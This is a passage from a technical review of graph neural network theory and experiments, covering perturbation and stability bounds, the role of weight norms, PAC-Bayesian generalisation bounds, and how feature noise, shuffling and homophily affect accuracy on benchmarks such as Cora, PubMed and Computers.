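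Tracking errors node by node gives a different bound that holds for any number of layers. The wrong neighbours change a node's averaging weights by a total of 2m/d, where m/d is the node's cross-class share. This is a special case of a formula that Gany and colleagues prove for attention weights. In each layer, the wrong neighbours therefore add an error of at most 2Rm/d before the weight matrices scale it. Later layers only average these errors.

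The result has a simple interpretation as a random walk. At each step, the walk moves to a node chosen evenly from the current node and its neighbours. Let c be the expected number of cross-class edges in a walk of L steps from node i, and let ρ be the product of all the weight norms. Then the node's error is at most

ρ(α + 2Rc)

In the four-node path, a two-step walk from node 2 crosses between classes 5/9 of a time on average. The bound on node 2's error is 0.2 + 2 × 1.2 × 5/9 = 1.53, and the true error is 0.68. The limits for the whole path are:

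| Limit | Value |
|---|---|
| True distance | 1.04 |
| Random-walk bound | 2.3 |
| Repaired two-layer bound | 3.0 |
| Limit that ignores the graph | 4.8 |
| Published bound of Azizpour and colleagues | 11.5 |
| Published bound of Tenorio and colleagues | 17.6 |

The random-walk bound depends on the share of cross-class neighbours rather than their number, so its edge part can be informative on a large graph. When nodes are weighted by their number of links, about 15% of steps in Cora cross fields, so two steps include 0.3 crossings on average. The edge part then averages 0.6ρR, compared with 2ρR for the limit that ignores the graph. The feature part is still a problem because a paper contains few of the words used in its field, which probably puts α close to R.

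### What the published bound leaves out

Deleting every edge reduces the edge term to zero, its minimum. By this measure, Cora would be better without its citations, but they raise a GCN's accuracy well above an MLP's. Same-class edges cannot lower the feature term either, because α√N assumes the worst case, in which averaging cancels no noise.

The edge term also grows with the size of the graph, even when nothing changes for any individual node. If we treat two separate copies of a large graph as one graph, each node's output stays the same and the true distance over all nodes grows by a factor of √2. The edge term grows by a factor of nearly 2√2, because √N, ‖Δ‖ and ‖X‖ each grow by a factor of √2.

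Tenorio and colleagues use ‖Δ‖/N to compare a dataset's original graph with the new graphs they build for it. Between datasets, this quantity has little to do with homophily:

| Graph | Edge homophily | ‖Δ‖/N |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.017 |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 0.015 |
| Air traffic, USA | 0.70 | 0.054 |
| Air traffic, Brazil | 0.43 | 0.182 |
| Squirrel | 0.22 | 0.079 |
| Actor | 0.22 | 0.020 |
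| Texas | 0.06 | 0.093 |

Actor's ‖Δ‖/N is close to Cora's, although most edges cross classes in Actor and only a minority do in Cora. The US airports graph has over three times Actor's homophily, but its ‖Δ‖/N is more than twice as large. The division by N explains much of this, because the square of ‖Δ‖/N is the average number of cross-class neighbours per node, divided by N. That average is about 0.7 in Cora and at least 3.1 in Actor, but Actor has almost three times as many nodes.

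The values are not fully comparable either. Texas's value matches √290/183, which counts each of its 290 directed cross-class links once, whereas Cora's counts each link in both directions. If Actor's value also counts only one direction, counting both would give at most 0.029. That is still far closer to Cora's value than one would expect from the two graphs' homophily.

### Stability bounds for graph filters

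An older line of research asks how much a network's output changes when its graph changes, without reference to classes. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, study graph filters, which add up repeated applications of a symmetric graph matrix M with a coefficient for each power:

H(M) = h₀I + h₁M + h₂M² + …

The matrix M can be, for example, the adjacency matrix or the Laplacian. The filter multiplies an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ by h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ² + …. If h changes slowly, a small shift in the eigenvalues has little effect on the output.

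Suppose the changed graph has the matrix M + E, where E has a spectral norm of at most ε, and the slope of h is at most C. Their first theorem then limits the change in the filter to

C(1 + δ√N)ε

plus terms of order ε². The number δ measures how far the eigenvectors of E differ from those of M, and it is at most 8. For a network with L layers and F features in each hidden layer, the bound grows by a further factor of LFᴸ⁻¹.

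This bound also contains √N, but here the factor comes from allowing for changes that mix the eigenvectors in any way. The factor disappears if the change scales all the edge weights by nearly the same proportion. For that case, Gama and colleagues prove a bound of 2Cε, provided the filter is nearly flat at large eigenvalues, which move furthest under this kind of scaling.

Gama and colleagues measure the change to the graph by its spectral norm, which can be much smaller than its Frobenius norm. Removing 10% of Cora's edges produces a change with a Frobenius norm of about 32. Gany and colleagues calculated a spectral norm of 4.2 when the removed edges were chosen at random and 9.2 when they came from densely connected parts of the graph.

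With this measure, their bound for GINs passed the informativeness test on Cora. For two to eight layers, it was 2% to 31% of the limit that ignores the change. On graphs of small molecules with at most three links per atom, it exceeded that limit at eight layers. The bound passed on Cora largely because a GIN sums over neighbours, so Cora's largest hub makes the limit itself very large. A bound that passes the test can still be far above the true change.

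### Measured changes in output

Gama and colleagues compared their bounds with measurements on film ratings. Their graph had 1,582 films, each linked to the ten with the most similar ratings, and the task was to predict a user's rating of *Star Wars*. They changed the edge weights artificially in one test and estimated them from less data in another. They found the bounds "not tight" in both tests and attributed this to the bounds allowing for arbitrary eigenvectors. At δ = 8, the factor 1 + δ√N is 319 for this graph.

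A bound can be closer to the true error if it accounts for which edges change. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Testa, Battiloro and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound in which each edge contributes according to how much the Laplacian's eigenvectors differ between its two ends. Edges between dense clusters usually contribute most. In tests of a one-layer network on 50 random graphs with two clusters each, with up to ten edges (6% of the total) removed, this bound was significantly tighter than that of Gama and colleagues. It is not a strict guarantee, because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes.

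In a bachelor's thesis, *Stability of Graph Neural Network*, Brown (2024) trained a three-layer TAGCN on Cora and then changed the graph's edges. Adding or removing one edge altered the output more when the nodes it joined had low degree, which fits the formula m/(dd*). With 100 changed edges the pattern disappeared, probably because each set contained a mix of degrees. The change in output grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges changed. For most ways of choosing the edges, the change in output was 2.5 to 3 times the norm of the change in the graph's matrix.

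These measurements mostly used random changes, but a bound has to hold for the worst one. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares the worst case with the average over inputs. For filters that apply the graph matrix only once, as each GCN layer does, it finds the worst-case measure "overly conservative" when few edges change. Changing a few edges alters only a few rows of the matrix, so the filter's output barely changes for most inputs. The worst-case input, however, is concentrated where the matrix changes.

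Even an exact value for the change in output would not determine the change in accuracy. In the film test with re-estimated edge weights, Gama and colleagues found that a network with filters restricted to be flat at large eigenvalues was about ten times as stable as an unrestricted one. On the unchanged graph, the two networks had almost the same typical rating errors, 0.83 and 0.84 points on a five-point scale.

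## What do the weight norms in the bound tell us?

The weight norms limit how much a GCN can magnify errors, but they limit the useful differences between classes in the same way. Shrinking the weights therefore lowers the perturbation bound even when every prediction stays the same. Whether an error changes a prediction depends on its size relative to the correct class's margin over the other classes.

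### How error grows from layer to layer

A weight matrix with spectral norm ω turns an input error of size e into an error of at most ωe. The ReLU doesn't increase this error, so the next layer's input error is also at most ωe. After L layers with the same norm, the error is at most ωᴸe, ignoring the extra growth that averaging can cause around hubs.

| Norm of each matrix | Factor after two layers | Factor after six layers |
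|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 11.4 |

Cross-class edges add new errors in every layer, but the factor is still ωᴸ because all L norms contribute to each error. The matrices before a layer enlarge the vectors that its edges mix, and the matrices after it enlarge the resulting error.

Multiplying the norms is exact only if the error always points in the direction each matrix stretches most. Suppose W₁ triples the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, while W₂ does the reverse. Both have norm 3, so the bound allows for a factor of 9, but applying both matrices only triples each entry.

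Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra's version of the bound, which covers any number of layers, can be looser still because it uses the largest norm, ω, for every layer. If two layers have norms of 4 and 1/4, the product is 1 but ω² is 16. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one weight matrix by 4 and dividing the other by 4 leaves every output unchanged, so this gap doesn't reflect the network's behaviour. Rescaling the layers to equal norms removes it.

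### Smaller weights can give the same predictions

Regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights that Tenorio and colleagues suggest, lowers the bound, but a smaller bound does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

For any positive number c, ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x). Halving both matrices in a two-layer ReLU network without biases therefore divides every score before the softmax by four, and the bound also falls to a quarter of its value. No prediction changes, because the same class still has the highest score. Only the probabilities change, moving closer together. For example, scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98% and 2%, while scores of 1 and 0 give 73% and 27%.

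The theorem needs the extra condition noted earlier, that the network maps different class means to different outputs. With zero weights, the bound is zero but every node gets the same output. Nonzero weights can also violate the condition. For example, a ReLU with a weight of 1 maps class means of −1 and −2 to 0.

Correct predictions need a stronger condition, because the outputs could differ and still give the highest score to the wrong class. In the ideal output, the true class must score higher than every other class by some margin g.

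### Error relative to the margin

Let E be the Frobenius norm of the difference between the actual and ideal scores, before any softmax. Suppose that at some node the ideal score for class a exceeds every other score by at least g, but the actual network prefers class b. The errors in the two scores must have closed the gap, so their absolute values add up to at least g. The sum of their squares is smallest when each is g/2, which gives g²/2. Every node that changes class therefore contributes at least g²/2 to E², and the number of such nodes is at most

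2E²/g²

Multiplying all the scores by c multiplies both E and g by c, so this limit doesn't change. For a large graph, the inequality guarantees that at least 90% of nodes keep their class if the root-mean-square error per node is below 0.22g.

Good training can improve the ratio of error to margin, but only up to a point. The two matrices lengthen a class mean by a factor of at most ρ₁ρ₂, and two entries of a vector can differ by at most √2 times its length. If μ is the length of the shortest class mean, g is therefore at most √2ρ₁ρ₂μ. The feature term of the theorem alone allows E to be as large as ρ₁ρ₂α√N. With these values, the limit on the number of changed nodes is

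2(ρ₁ρ₂α√N)²/(√2ρ₁ρ₂μ)² = N(α/μ)²

The weight norms cancel, so whatever the weights are, the theorem can't rule out that every node changes class unless the feature noise α is smaller than μ. For binary features such as Cora's, α can be smaller than μ only if the average word in a paper occurs in more than half of the papers in that paper's field. That is implausible for Cora, whose papers use about 18 of the 1,433 words in the dictionary. Regularisation therefore can't make the theorem informative about Cora's predicted classes.

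### When controlling the norms could help

A penalty on the weights can still improve predictions by changing which features the network relies on. Suppose only the first of two features separates the classes, and the network gives both a weight of 1. Setting the second weight to 0 keeps the margin the same and reduces the norm from √2 to 1. It also stops noise in the second feature from affecting the output.

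Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, making the norm 1. Doing this once after training only rescales the outputs of a ReLU network without biases, so its predicted classes stay the same. Doing it throughout training can change what the network learns. Once a network trained without normalisation classifies all its training nodes correctly, it can reduce its loss just by enlarging its weights. If the norms are fixed, it has to widen the margin in some other way.

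The best norm also depends on the graph. In the two-class model from earlier, each averaging step multiplies the difference between the class means by 2h − 1. To restore the original difference after two layers, the weights must multiply it by 1.65 at h = 8/9 but by 81 at h = 5/9. A weight penalty that suits a homophilic graph may therefore be too strong for a graph with many cross-class edges.

### Orthonormal weights and noisy features

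The most detailed experiments on weight norms use a stricter constraint than weight decay, so they don't show how well ordinary regularisation works. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) proposed the graph convolutional orthonormal robust network (GCORN), a GCN whose weight matrices are approximately orthonormal. The columns of an orthonormal matrix have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another.

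A matrix can stretch vectors by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values measure these amounts, and the largest is the spectral norm. In an orthonormal matrix, all the singular values equal 1. GCORN moves the singular values of its weight matrices towards 1 each time the network computes its output. In the simplest version, one step replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Because training takes these steps into account, the network learns weights that work well under the constraint.

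Abbahaddou and colleagues trained networks with two graph convolutions and an MLP on top, and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared GCORN with an ordinary GCN and with Parseval regularisation, which only penalises departures from orthonormality. One test added random Gaussian noise to the features. Another used the network's gradients to find especially harmful changes. The table gives accuracy for the stronger of two noise levels and for the gradient-based attack:

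| Graph | Noise: GCN | Noise: Parseval | Noise: GCORN | Attack: GCN | Attack: Parseval | Attack: GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 41.7% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| CiteSeer | 38.2% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 52.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| PubMed | 60.1% | 61.3% | 65.8% | 66.1% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
| coauthor-cs | 69.9% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 79.6% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66.4% | 66.1% | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |

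The improvement came with little loss of accuracy on clean data. On Cora, the GCN scored 79.2% without noise and 68.4% at the lower noise level, while GCORN scored 78.8% and 77.1%. A more precise version of GCORN reached 80.8% and 78.6% but took almost four times as long to train as the GCN.

Tests on whole graphs showed the same pattern. On three collections of proteins and molecules, noise lowered the GCN's accuracy by 4.9 to 8.6 points and GCORN's by 1.3 to 3.0. Without noise, their accuracies were within a point of each other. The constraint also raised the accuracy of graph isomorphism networks on Cora at the higher noise level from 54.5% to 66.7%.

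GCORN also helped against changes to edges, though less consistently. One attack, DICE, deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. When DICE could change up to 10% of the edges, GCORN beat the GCN by 4.0 points on Cora and 10.5 on CiteSeer, but trailed it by 1.3 on PubMed. Under a different attack on PubMed's edges, GCORN scored 71.8%, while GNNGuard, a defence that prunes suspicious edges, scored 84.8%.

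When Abbahaddou and colleagues combined an attack on Cora's edges with feature noise at a nominal scale of 5, the ordinary GCN scored 76.7%. Feature noise alone had reduced its score to 41.7% at a scale of 1, so the scales in the two tests are evidently not comparable.

### Why orthonormal weights help

Abbahaddou and colleagues explain GCORN's robustness with a bound on expected vulnerability, which is the probability that a random change to the features moves the output by more than a fixed threshold. The bound is proportional to the product of the weight norms. Shrinking the weights lowers this probability even if no predicted class changes, so the bound has the same weakness as the perturbation bound. The accuracy results are stronger evidence because they depend only on the predicted classes.

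The theory and the method also use different norms. The bound measures each matrix by its largest sum of absolute values along a row or column, whereas orthonormality fixes the spectral norm at 1. For a 16-by-16 orthonormal matrix, that sum can be anywhere from 1 to 4.

Small norms alone can't explain the gains, since dividing a trained GCN's weights by their norms wouldn't change its predictions if it has no biases. GCORN must have learned different directions or a different balance between them. Perhaps an ordinary GCN stretches a few directions much more than the rest, so that noise in those directions overwhelms the differences between classes. Comparing GCORN with spectral normalisation would test this, because spectral normalisation fixes only the largest singular value. All five graphs in the table are fairly homophilic, so the results may not carry over to graphs where most edges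 cross classes.

*Which Graph Shift Operator?* (2026) uses the same method to study the averaging matrix separately from the weights, and reports no loss of performance. It argues that orthonormal weights preserve all lengths and angles. A layer that reduces 1,433 word features to 16 hidden units cannot do this because it has to discard most directions, though training can still determine which ones it keeps.

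Other work addresses robustness before or after training. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a bound that links robustness to the initial weights and the number of training epochs. Abbahaddou's thesis includes RobustCRF, which adjusts a trained network's predictions so that similar inputs get similar outputs. RobustCRF leaves the weights unchanged, so it can make a network more robust without controlling its weight norms.

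### Weight norms in generalisation bounds

Weight norms also appear in bounds on generalisation, which compare a network's error on its training data with its error on new data. Liao, Urtasun and Zemel (2020), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks*, proved such a bound for GCNs that classify whole graphs. The error on new graphs is at most the share of training graphs on which the correct class leads by no more than a chosen margin γ, plus a term of order

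√(K · ρ₁²ρ₂²⋯ρ_L² · Σ(‖W_i‖²/ρ_i²) / (γ²m))

and a small allowance for chance. Here m is the number of training graphs, ρ_i is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W_i, and ‖W_i‖ is its Frobenius norm. K depends on the size of the features, the width and depth of the network, and the largest node degree.

The proof adds small random changes to the weights. If a network's predictions stay the same under these changes, they don't depend on precise weight values, so the network is less likely to have memorised its training data. If the change to each of the L weight matrices has a norm of at most 1/L of that matrix's norm, the changed matrices together can magnify a vector by at most (1 + 1/L)ᴸ times the product of the original norms. The factor (1 + 1/L)ᴸ is less than e, about 2.72, for any L, so the bound on the change in output stays proportional to that product.

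Unlike the perturbation bound, this one divides the product of the norms by the margin γ. If halving two weight matrices divides all scores by four, dividing γ by four leaves the bound unchanged. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the related fact that rescaling layers to equal spectral norms doesn't change the product or the sum.

The sum gives a reason to doubt that orthonormal weights are best for generalisation. Each ratio ‖W_i‖²/ρ_i² is 1 if the matrix stretches only one direction, and reaches its maximum if all its singular values are equal, as in an orthonormal matrix. For a 128-by-128 matrix, the maximum is 128. At the same spectral norms and margin, the bound is therefore smaller for matrices that stretch mainly a few directions. GCORN's use of many directions does not clearly reduce its clean accuracy, so this factor may matter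 little in practice.

The bounds are far too large to predict actual error rates, which can't exceed 1. Liao and colleagues calculated their bound for related message-passing networks that reuse the same weights at every step. The lowest value on four real datasets was about 4,700, for networks of depth two on a protein dataset. At depth four it was about 4 billion. They described the bounds as vacuous and noted that their analysis doesn't account for how training chooses the weights.

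*Topology-Aware PAC-Bayesian Generalization Analysis for Graph Neural Networks* (Yi, 2026) replaces the largest degree in this bound with the spectral norm of the averaging matrix. That norm is 1 for Kipf and Welling's matrix, so large hubs don't increase the bound. Yi also objects to adding equally strong noise to all the weights, since the output is much more sensitive to some weights than to others, and proves tighter bounds by taking this into account. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) allows for attacks on the features. If no node's feature vector is longer than B and an attack can change it by up to ε, the analysis replaces B with B + ε.

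Most of these results treat graphs as independent examples, which doesn't fit node classification on a single graph such as Cora. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) instead analyses multilayer networks on one fixed graph. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification* (2025) also covers node classification, but it assumes a limit on each weight matrix's spectral norm, so it doesn't establish how large the norms become in training.

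## How much accuracy do noisy features cost, and when does the graph make up for them?

On graphs where most neighbours share a class, a graph neural network can still classify most nodes correctly when the features carry no information. On the university web graphs, losing that information cuts accuracy to about half. The graph helps most where features are weak or labels are few, and it can lower accuracy where features are strong.

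### Replacing the features or the graph

Azizpour and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets under five conditions: the original data, an MLP, and three kinds of corrupted data. "Shuffled" gives each node the features of a randomly chosen node. "Noise" replaces every feature with an independent Gaussian value. "Random graph" keeps the features but places the same number of edges at random. Photo and Computers are graphs that link Amazon products people often buy together, with words from reviews as features. Each value is the mean accuracy over five runs, with 70% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

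| Dataset | Network | Original | MLP | Shuffled | Noise | Random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.8% | 74.2% | 76.5% | 82.9% | 37.0% |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 74.4% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 67.4% | 35.1% |
| PubMed | GCN | 88.9% | 88.7% | 47.4% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| Photo | GIN | 94.0% | 88.7% | 66.8% | 89.9% | 30.5% |
| Computers | GIN | 90.6% | 81.6% | 51.1% | 85.5% | 37.6% |
| Cornell | TAGCN | 74.6% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 49.2% | 67.6% |
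| Texas | TAGCN | 82.7% | 82.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| Wisconsin | TAGCN | 82.8% | 83.6% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 78.4% |

On Cora, noise lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 2.9 points, and the GCN still beat an MLP trained on the real words by 8.7 points. Networks trained on noise also beat the MLP on Photo and Computers. On PubMed, noise lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, although edge homophily there is about the same as in Cora. PubMed's features are much better than Cora's, since an MLP reaches 88.7% with them, so noise removed more useful information.

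The random graph had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy by 49 points on Cora and 64 on Photo, but only 4 to 12 on the university graphs. An average over random neighbours has nearly the same expected value whatever the node's class, and a product in Photo has about 31 neighbours, which outweigh its own features. The smaller losses on the university graphs may be partly due to the choice of network, since a TAGCN can learn to ignore the neighbours, unlike a GCN. Each group of graphs was tested with a different type of network, so we can't separate the effect of the network from that of the graphs. Accuracy on the university graphs also varied by 2 to 9 points between runs.

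### Why noise can work as features

A random vector identifies its node because the vectors of two nodes barely overlap. With 1,433 independent values per node, as in Cora, their dot product is typically about 3% of either vector's squared length. Suppose papers a and b both cite paper c. After averaging, the vectors of a and b each contain part of c's vector. If a is a labelled theory paper, training raises the theory score of any vector that contains part of c's, including b's. The GCN in effect spreads labels along the edges, which works if papers with common neighbours tend to be in the same field.

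This mechanism depends on having labelled neighbours. A paper with four links has about three when 70% of papers are labelled, but would average only 0.2 with Kipf and Welling's 140 labels, so noise might reduce accuracy far more in their setting.

On Texas, where few linked pages share a class, the network trained on noise did no better than always predicting the largest class. The training set also had only about 128 pages, which is little data for learning a more complicated pattern.

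Noise reduction doesn't explain the results on Cora, because pure noise contains no signal to recover. The GCN has to use the noise that remains after averaging. Liu, Ying and colleagues prove in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks* that averaging removes more noise when the graph is larger and each average spreads its weight more evenly. Among graphs of a given size, the complete graph, where every node links to every other, removes the most noise by their measure. It would also give every node the same average, so no classifier could tell the nodes apart.

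In *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025), Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues repeated the noise test on Computers with a two-layer GCN and logistic regression, a linear classifier that ignores the graph. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most members of a class and rarely assigns other nodes to it, and averaged it over the ten product categories. With noise, logistic regression's score fell from 0.833 to 0.079, while the GCN's rose slightly from 0.853 to 0.859. With a tenth of the training labels, the GCN scored 0.815 on noise and 0.835 on the real features.

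The GIN in the table above scored 90.6% with both the features and the graph, more than the 85.5% it reached with noise or the MLP's 81.6%. This is evidence against Subedi and colleagues' conclusion that the graph makes the features redundant on this dataset. The two experiments use different metrics and training sets, but their GCN probably failed to combine the features with the graph. With about 36 neighbours per product, a GCN gives a product's own words very little weight.

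### What the feature term predicts for noise

The feature term of the perturbation bound is the same with or without the graph, so it gives no reason to expect feature noise to greatly reduce the accuracy of logistic regression while barely affecting the GCN.

The bound also greatly overstates the damage on Cora. If words are encoded as 0s and 1s, a paper with 18 words lies at most about 4 units from its class mean, whereas a vector of 1,433 Gaussian values lies about 38 units from its class mean. Smaller weights could offset that change in scale but not the ratio of noise to class mean, which is about 20 for a class of 387 such vectors. At that ratio, the bound allows every prediction to change.

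The underlying problem is that the bound's ideal output comes from the class means, which differ only by chance when the features are pure noise. The trained GCN succeeds by recognising particular neighbourhoods, so its distance from that output has little to do with its accuracy.

### Why shuffled features do worse than noise

Accuracy was higher with noise than with shuffled features on all eight datasets, by 29 points on PubMed and 34 on Computers. Azizpour and colleagues attribute this to the pairwise term P in their bound, which shuffling increases.

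But the distances between Gaussian noise vectors are larger still. Two Cora papers with 18 words each and none in common are 6 apart, while two noise vectors are about 54 apart. At equal weights, P is therefore larger for noise, and the bound would favour the shuffled features.

A more likely reason is that shuffled features distinguish papers less well than noise does. Many papers share common words, and two 18-word papers with three words in common overlap by 17%. Shuffling should then lower accuracy more on datasets with fewer distinct words, and it does on the three citation graphs. The accuracy gap between noise and shuffled features is 4 points on CiteSeer (3,703 words), 6 on Cora (1,433) and 29 on PubMed (500). Weight decay, the training penalty on large weights, may add to the gap because the small values in word features need larger weights to produce the same scores.

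Another of their experiments fits this account. They retrained the GCN using only the 2% of Cora's words that mattered most to the trained network, about 29 words. It scored 79.2%, less than the 82.9% it reached with 1,433 columns of noise. The 29 words are more informative about a paper's field than noise is, but they can't distinguish thousands of papers from one another.

### Errors in part of the data

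Real datasets usually contain some errors rather than pure noise. In *To What Extent Does Quality Matter?*, Vatter, Rochau and colleagues (2025) varied what share of the training features they changed and by how much, on 12 graphs with six types of network. On a graph of computer science researchers, changing half of the features lowered accuracy by only about 5%. On PubMed, accuracy fell steadily as they changed more features. They attribute the difference to PubMed's low number of links per node, and conclude that a GCN can tolerate changes to about 40% of the features.

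The experiment doesn't support that figure, because it also replaced the class with a random one for the same share of training data. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount whatever the size of the feature changes, from 0% to 100% of the original value. At 0% the features are unchanged, so the random labels must have caused most of the loss.

The changes were also mild for word data. A percentage change leaves a zero at zero, so it cannot add a false word, and in a dataset like Cora it could affect only about 18 of a paper's 1,433 entries.

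The results make sense if they are read as a test of label errors. With 15 classes, replacing half of the labels at random leaves 53% correct and spreads the errors thinly over the other 14 classes. PubMed's standard training set has only 60 labels, so each wrong one matters more. That could explain its steady decline just as well as its low number of links does.

Rounding the features gives cleaner evidence because it can't change a class label. Two decimal places worked as well as full precision on PubMed and on the citation graph ogbn-arxiv. On ogbn-products, results were unstable with fewer than eight decimal places, perhaps because some of its useful values are very small.

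### Shuffling features within a class

Even when all neighbours' classes stay the same, it matters which members of a class link to each other. In *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) shuffled features only among nodes of the same class. This changes neither homophily nor what an MLP could learn about the classes. The accuracy of the MLP stayed the same, and so did the accuracy of label propagation, which uses only edges and known labels.

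The graph neural network GCNII gained an average of 4 points of accuracy on 12 graphs with high homophily, and 10 points on Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora. On 12 graphs with low homophily, it gained an average of 0.5 points. Two other graph neural networks, one of which uses attention, showed similar trends.

The shared deviations described earlier are the likely cause, because averaging can't cancel them. Shuffling scatters the features of papers on the same topic across the field, so neighbours no longer deviate in the same direction. Lee and colleagues proved that, in a random-graph model without self-loops, a simple classifier's error after averaging is lowest when links within and between classes don't depend on the features.

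They measured this dependence by subtracting the class mean from every node's features, then comparing each node's distance to its neighbours with its distance to all other nodes. In 24 benchmark graphs, the two distances differed by only about 6% on average, but even that can matter. If neighbours are 6% closer than other nodes, their deviations from their class means have a correlation of about 0.12. In the two-class example with eight neighbours, seven of them in the node's own class, a correlation of 0.12 among all nine nodes raises the error from 1.0% to 4.8%.

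Shuffling within classes requires knowing the test nodes' classes, so it can't be used to improve real predictions, but it is a useful test of the bounds. It leaves the class means, the feature noise α, the size of the features and the cross-class edges unchanged, so the two-layer bound stays exactly the same while accuracy changes by up to 10 points. The pairwise term P changes in the wrong direction. When linked papers start out more similar than other papers in their field, shuffling increases the distance across links, which have by far the largest weights in P, so the bound rises along with accuracy. P adds up distances without regard to direction, so it doesn't account for independent deviations cancelling.

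Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Lee and colleagues shuffled half of all nodes' features regardless of class before shuffling within classes. The within-class shuffle then helped less, because the features had less class information to recover. In the second, they used each node's list of neighbours as its only features. Such features usually work badly, because linked nodes have similar lists and averaging them adds little. After shuffling within classes, the lists could work as well as the original features.

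Roman-empire was an exception, with accuracy falling steadily as more features were shuffled. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because its words form an unusually long chain. Another possibility is that the exact word matters as well as its class. "Is" and "has" may have the same grammatical role, but different roles tend to follow them, and shuffling removes that clue.

### Which classes gain from the graph

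Subedi and colleagues also compared their GCN with logistic regression for each product category in Computers. The table gives averages over three amounts of training labels. Homophily here is the share of a category's neighbours that belong to the same category.

| Category | Homophily | F1 without the graph | Change with the GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.73 | +0.163 |
| 6 | 51% | 0.52 | +0.065 |
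| 5 | 92% | 0.89 | +0.057 |
| 2 | 89% | 0.90 | +0.045 |
| 7 | 91% | 0.87 | +0.030 |
| 9 | 78% | 0.84 | +0.019 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.85 | +0.007 |
| 8 | 67% | 0.76 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.88 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.88 | −0.053 |

They conclude that a GCN hurts accuracy only when homophily is low and features are strong. Categories 1 and 3 meet both conditions, but accuracy rose slightly in category 1, so only category 3 supports the rule. The rule also can't explain why categories 0 and 8 differ so much, since their homophily and feature strength are nearly the same.

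The graph helps when it separates classes that the features confuse, but it adds mistakes when it mixes classes that the features already separate. With a tenth of the labels, logistic regression mistook 21.8% of category 0 for category 4. Only 7.5% of category 0's neighbours are in category 4, so the graph could correct most of these mistakes, and the GCN reduced them to 2.3%. Logistic regression mistook only 0.9% of category 3 for category 4, but 24% of category 3's neighbours are in category 4, and the GCN raised the error to 3.4%.

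The loss in category 3 could come from deviations that neighbours share, or from uneven neighbourhoods, with some products in category 3 surrounded mostly by products in category 4. Independent noise would not produce it. Averaging over 36 neighbours roughly halves the distance between the two categories, but it would also divide independent noise by six, so the signal-to-noise ratio should triple.

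The graph also helps more when fewer labels are available. The GCN led logistic regression by 0.060 with a tenth of the training labels, but by only 0.020 with all of them. Results on PubMed from two studies follow the same pattern. Averaging added 7.6 points with Kipf and Welling's 60 labels in one study, while the GCN led the MLP by only 0.2 points with 70% of the nodes labelled in the other.

The graph's effect can also differ between features. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let Your Features Tell The Differences*, argue that averaging some features can give worse results than not averaging them. Their method, as Azizpour and colleagues describe it, scores each feature by how much its averaged values reveal about the classes, then sends some features to a graph neural network and the rest to an MLP.

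### Better features and different networks

Improving the features can turn a gain from the graph into a loss. In the roman-empire experiments described earlier, Maji and colleagues replaced fixed word vectors (fastText) with ones that depend on the sentence, such as those from the language model RoBERTa. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 18 classes, with each model's lead over the MLP in brackets. H2GCN and GAT-sep, like GCN-sep, keep a node's own vector separate.

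| Network | FastText | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 53.4 | 76.4 |
| GAT | 39.0 (−14.5) | 52.6 (−23.8) |
| GCN | 65.1 (+11.6) | 68.6 (−7.8) |
| GCNII | 71.0 (+17.5) | 79.4 (+2.9) |
| H2GCN | 75.3 (+21.9) | 84.0 (+7.6) |
| GraphSAGE | 78.1 (+24.6) | 84.4 (+8.0) |
| GCN-sep | 83.4 (+30.0) | 85.7 (+9.3) |
| GAT-sep | 83.5 (+30.1) | 87.0 (+10.6) |

The MLP gained 23 points from the better vectors, more than any graph neural network did. This is probably because a word's neighbours in the graph come mostly from its own sentence, so its RoBERTa vector already contains much of what they would add. The ordinary GCN went from 11.6 points ahead of the MLP to 7.8 behind. GCN-sep stayed ahead because it keeps a word's own vector separate, so it can use the neighbours without mixing them into that vector.

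A model that scores well with one set of features may score much lower with a weaker set. Maji and colleagues also trained a small language model on the Roman Empire article alone, to produce deliberately weak feature vectors. With these features, GAT-sep fell to 58.8 and GCN-sep to 67.4, but both still beat the MLP's 44.3. In this test, the graph made up for part of the loss in feature quality despite its very low homophily.

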